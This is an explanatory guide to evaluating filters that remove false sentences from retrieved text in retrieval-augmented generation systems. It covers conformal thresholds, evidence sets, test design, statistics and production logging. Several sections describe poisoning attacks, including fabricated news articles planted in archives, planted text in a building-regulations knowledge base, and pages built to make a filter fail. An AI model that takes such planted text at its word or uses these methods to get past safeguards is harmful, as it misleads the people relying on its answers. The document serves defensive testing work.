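If deleting a true sentence is as harmful as keeping a false one, the filter should delete any sentence that is more than 50% likely to be false. If the sentence is the only one that answers the question, and losing it when it's true would be nine times as harmful as repeating a falsehood, the threshold is 90%. These thresholds work only if the probabilities are accurate, and the confidence scores that language models give often aren't.

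### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Conformal filtering doesn't need accurate probabilities. It uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps a chosen share of the useful text, and it works with any score. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, used it to filter retrieved snippets for relevance, not truth. The procedure has four steps:

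1. Choose a share of relevant snippets that the filter may lose, $\alpha$.
2. Collect calibration snippets, label which ones help answer their question, and give each a score, where lower means more relevant.
3. Sort the scores of the $n$ relevant snippets from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. Keep a new snippet if its score is no higher than the threshold.

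Suppose that nine relevant calibration snippets have the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.62, and the developer wants to keep 80% of relevant text. The threshold is the score at position $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, which is 0.41. A new relevant snippet's score could fall in any of ten places: below the lowest score, between two neighbours or above the highest. Each place is equally likely, and eight of the ten are at or below the threshold, so the filter keeps 80% of relevant text. Keeping 95% would require position 10, which doesn't exist with nine examples, so the filter would have to keep everything. The developer would need at least 19 relevant examples to set a threshold for 95%.

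The places are equally likely only if the new snippets resemble the calibration snippets, as if someone had drawn them all at random from the same pool. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two research collections, using separate topics for calibration and testing, and report that it met its targets on both. On one collection, NeuCLIR, they also scored the answers against facts that people had listed for each topic. Without filtering, the answers scored 0.69 out of 1. One version of the filter scored snippets by their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and the other used GPT-4o's relevance ratings.

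| Target share of relevant snippets kept | Embeddings: text removed | Embeddings: answer score | GPT-4o: text removed | GPT-4o: answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

The gains at 95% and 90% are small but statistically significant, and the scores at 80% don't differ significantly from the unfiltered score. Simply keeping the 30 best-ranked snippets removed 30% of the text but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets. These shares depend on relevance labels from the language model Llama 3.3 70B, though the researchers checked a tenth of the labels by hand.

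A developer could adapt the procedure to detect false statements by scoring how likely each sentence is to be false and calibrating on sentences known to be true. This would limit how many true sentences the filter removes, but not how many false ones it keeps. If the score can't separate true sentences from false ones, a filter that keeps 95% of the true sentences will also keep about 95% of the false ones.

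The guarantee also holds only on average. If 5% of true sentences report events after the knowledge cutoff, a filter could delete all of them and still keep 95% of true sentences. Calibrating separately on recent claims would reveal this, but the developer would need labelled examples of recent true claims and would have to replace them as they aged.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested context-driven decomposition, tested a related filter that removes claims from a model's answer rather than from its sources. They set its threshold so that a filtered answer has a chosen probability of containing no false claims. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share of fully true answers fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share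 back to the target, but the filter then deleted every claim in many more answers. The usual measure counts these empty answers as successes because they contain nothing false.

### Finding evidence for and against a claim

A truth filter can also use conformal thresholds to collect its evidence. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) sorts the passages retrieved for a claim into a set that supports it and a set that refutes it, each with its own threshold. A passage can land in both sets or neither. If the retrieved passages include at least one that genuinely supports the claim, the support set will contain such a passage with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The same holds for refutation. This guarantee again requires exchangeability.

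One of their examples is the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and goes into the support set, while another revision of the same paragraph gives 40,627 and goes into the refutation set. A filter that looked only for contradictions would find the second revision and might delete the claim, although the evidence is split.

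With a target of 90%, the method found supporting evidence for 92.1% of claims and refuting evidence for 92.9% on VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions. On FEVER, where page topics varied more, the figures were only 83.3% and 81.5%. With a target of 80%, the figure for refuting evidence on FEVER was 67.3%, 12.7 points too low. The calibration claims also came from FEVER, so calibrating on the same dataset doesn't ensure that the calibration and test claims are exchangeable. Shuffling the claims before dividing them into these two sets reduced the shortfall.

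The guarantee covers only whether the method finds evidence, so its verdicts can still be wrong. When Jenkins and Cardei used a weaker model to score the passages, the method still found supporting evidence for 87.7% of VitaminC claims, but the accuracy of its verdicts fell to 51.6%. They also tried the method in a small working RAG system. The search found no supporting passage for 176 of 194 claims, yet the method labelled more than half of the unsupported claims as supported. It never abstained on the 142 claims for which the search found no evidence either way.

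A truth filter could use the two sets cautiously by deleting a sentence only if the refutation set contains a passage and the support set is empty. If both contain passages, the filter should keep the sentence and mark the disagreement. Dates still need a separate check, because if the search returns only old pages that call the Riemann hypothesis unsolved, the filter may delete a newer sentence that reports a proof.

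### Building the test contexts

A test needs questions with known answers, preferably from the system's own logs, and passages from its own retriever. Passages collected in other ways can be unrealistically good. For example, Yigit-Sert found clean passages by putting the correct answer into the search query, which a working system can't do. Reviewers should check the passages for errors before the developer uses them as the clean versions. The developer then makes a corrupted copy of each passage by changing a statement relevant to the answer, and runs the system on both versions with and without the filter.

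The corrupted copies should include subtle errors. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, attacked AI forecasting systems by adding fabricated articles to the news archives they search. A filter meant to remove fabricated passages stopped wholly invented articles but missed genuine articles with one changed fact. The test should also include true passages about the wrong date or place, like those Wang and colleagues wrote for MisleadQA, because a truth filter should keep them.

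Mistakes in the test code can ruin the clean condition. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the same study for this reason. To corrupt a share $p$ of $k$ passages, the old code calculated the number to change as

$$m = \max(1, \lfloor kp \rfloor)$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is never zero, so the contexts that were supposed to be clean could each contain a corrupted passage. The code also had the opposite problem, because it could change a passage only if it found something to change. When Fasolino asked it to alter a number in all three passages, it succeeded in 6% of cases.

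The new version logs every edit. Among questions that the model had answered correctly from clean text, it got 0.4% wrong when the code had changed nothing and 72.0% wrong when the code had changed all three passages. A developer should keep the same kind of log and have the code check that each clean context is identical to the original.

### Including facts from after the cutoff

A second set of questions should cover true events from after the filter's knowledge cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie asked models whether news passages were fabricated, the models flagged the fabrications but also nearly half of the genuine news. A test using only older facts would have missed these false positives.

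A recently published claim isn't necessarily new to the model. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had six models write fact-checks from memory for 901 claims published in the last three months of 2025, then compared the evidence with that in professional fact-checks. By this measure, the models may have been able to check 17% to 29% of the claims without new information, often because the answer followed from older facts. Such claims raised the models' F1 scores by up to 11.3 points.

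The developer should therefore ask the filter's model each question without any documents and drop those it can answer. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test of search agents that similarly excludes questions most leading models can answer without web tools. A matched set of older facts helps separate the effect of age from general difficulty. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) uses this design, with one batch of facts from late 2021 and another from mid-2025. The developer has to replace the new facts regularly as they age, and *OKBench* (2025) presents an automated way to write questions about recent knowledge.

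Each true report also needs an invented one on a similar subject. Otherwise, a filter that accepted every new claim would get a perfect score.

### Comparing the text before and after

Code can compare each context before and after filtering. On corrupted contexts, it checks whether the planted error is gone. On clean contexts, every deletion is a false removal if the reviewers were right that the context contains no false statements. For a filter that writes text, the code should also list every name, date and number that changed, since editing can damage sentences that the filter classified as true.

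The developer should then measure how often a context that was sufficient to answer the question stays sufficient after filtering. Chen and colleagues use a similar measure in their conformal study, but for answers instead of contexts. They count only answers that contained enough correct information before filtering, so the result reflects only losses caused by the filter.

The comparison should use the exact text that the reader model receives, because deleted text can reach it by another route. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a filter in a question-answering system for UK building regulations. The filter blocked documents missing from an approved list, including the text of a legitimate amendment. But the system had also built a network of linked facts from its documents, and the amendment's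 wording reached the model through that network in 14 of 16 cases. Measured accuracy didn't fall when the filter blocked the amendment, but only because the model was still receiving its wording.

### Counting the answers that change

For each question, the developer records whether the answer was right, wrong or an abstention, with and without the filter. Abstentions need a separate count because a system can avoid false answers by refusing to answer. An experiment by He tested every combination of three defences against planted text. Most combinations met the target for stopping attacks, but those that included a check on the final answer met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. They also lowered accuracy on clean questions by up to 74 points. An abstention doesn't prove that the model rejected the falsehood. In Fasolino's test, 58% of the answers that repeated a planted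 value also declined to commit to an answer.

Average accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Zhang and Stadie's attack moved forecasts towards the outcome the attacker had chosen, but average accuracy barely changed because that outcome sometimes turned out to be right.

McNemar's test shows whether the changes favour the filter by more than chance would explain. It compares the number of answers that turned right with the number that turned wrong, ignoring the rest. If the filter had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. In Fasolino's faulty clean condition, 14 answers turned wrong and 1 turned right. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tries. This unlikely result helped to expose the bug.

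A few dozen questions are rarely enough to test a filter. Suppose a filter raises accuracy by 3 points on 100 questions. If it fixed 20 answers and broke 17, chance would produce a difference at least that large 74% of the time. If it fixed 3 and broke none, chance would do so 25% of the time. Small losses on clean text are even harder to rule out. When a filter breaks none of $n$ answers, its true rate of broken answers could still be as high as about $3/n$. To rule out a rate of 0.17%, the highest tolerable for the filtering prompt in the earlier example, a developer would need about 1,700 clean questions with no broken answers.

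A model's answers also vary from run to run. Fasolino ran identical prompts twice, and the answers matched word for word 88% of the time, though the number of correct answers hardly changed (115 and 114 out of 147). Running the unfiltered system twice shows how many answers can be expected to change without a filter.

Developers should test every combination of a system's filters, because one filter can hide or undo the effect of another. Zhang and Stadie tested passage filtering together with a defence that splits the archive into parts and forecasts from each separately. With no attack, the combination discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of the system's decisions. It also needed 48 model calls per question instead of one.

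### Deleting sentences at random

Another condition, in which as many sentences are deleted from each context as the filter removed, but at random, shows whether the filter's judgments matter. It is needed because shortening a context can help by itself, particularly if the retrieved text is poor. Fasolino's model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no context and 77.6% with clean retrieved passages. The two conditions used different instructions, so the gap is approximate, but almost any deletion might have looked useful in that system.

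The filter should clearly beat random deletion on corrupted contexts and do less damage on clean ones. Otherwise, its choices of what to delete add nothing. Repeating the random deletion several times per context makes the comparison more reliable. A filter that rewrites text needs a different control, such as a paraphrase by the same model with no instruction to remove anything. The developer should also test the unfiltered text with a simple instruction to override false claims, because a filter that can't beat this isn't worth the extra computation.

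### Reviewing a sample by hand

Automatic scoring covers only planted errors. Real documents contain others, so people should also check a random sample of the filter's deletions on ordinary retrieved text. If 30 of 100 sampled deletions removed false sentences, the share among all deletions is probably between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to show that most of the sentences the filter deletes are true.

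Reviewers should see each sentence in its original context, with access to current sources but not to the filter's verdict. They also need a sample of the sentences the filter kept, because the deleted ones don't include the errors it missed. Every case in which filtering turned a right answer wrong is worth reading, because these cases show which kinds of true statement the filter rejects.

If the filter has an adjustable threshold, the developer should choose it using one half of the questions and report results on the other half. A threshold chosen and tested on the same questions will look better than it is. Questions about the same page or event should go in the same half.

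### Running the filter in production

The filter can first run on real traffic with its deletions logged but not applied. The log then shows what it would have deleted and which answers would have changed. This also gives a more realistic estimate of how often retrieved text contains errors than a test set with planted errors does.

The filter should never overwrite the stored documents. The system should keep the original passage beside the filtered one and log each deleted sentence with the reason, the evidence, the date and the version of the filter's model. A sudden rise in deletions on one subject may be due to an attack or a flood of bad pages, but it may also mean that something new has happened.

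The system should fall back to the unfiltered text in these cases:

- The filter times out or returns output that the code can't read.
- It deletes more than a set share of a passage, such as a third.
- The context was sufficient to answer the question before filtering but not afterwards, and a new search doesn't settle the matter.

In the last case, the reader model should receive the deleted sentence, labeled with the reason for doubt. If the system falls back to the original text when the filter fails, attackers can write a page that makes it fail, so any step that strips planted instructions should still apply to that text. When a wrong answer could do serious harm, it is safer for the system to abstain or pass the question to a person.

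The developer should repeat the test at regular intervals and whenever the filter, reader or retriever changes. A filter with a fixed knowledge cutoff gets more out of date every month, so its results on recent facts will probably worsen even if the code stays the same. After an upgrade to a newer model, the system can recheck the old deletions in the log. For the Riemann passage, a newer filter would find the deleted sentence about the November proof there, and the system could restore it because the original is still there.
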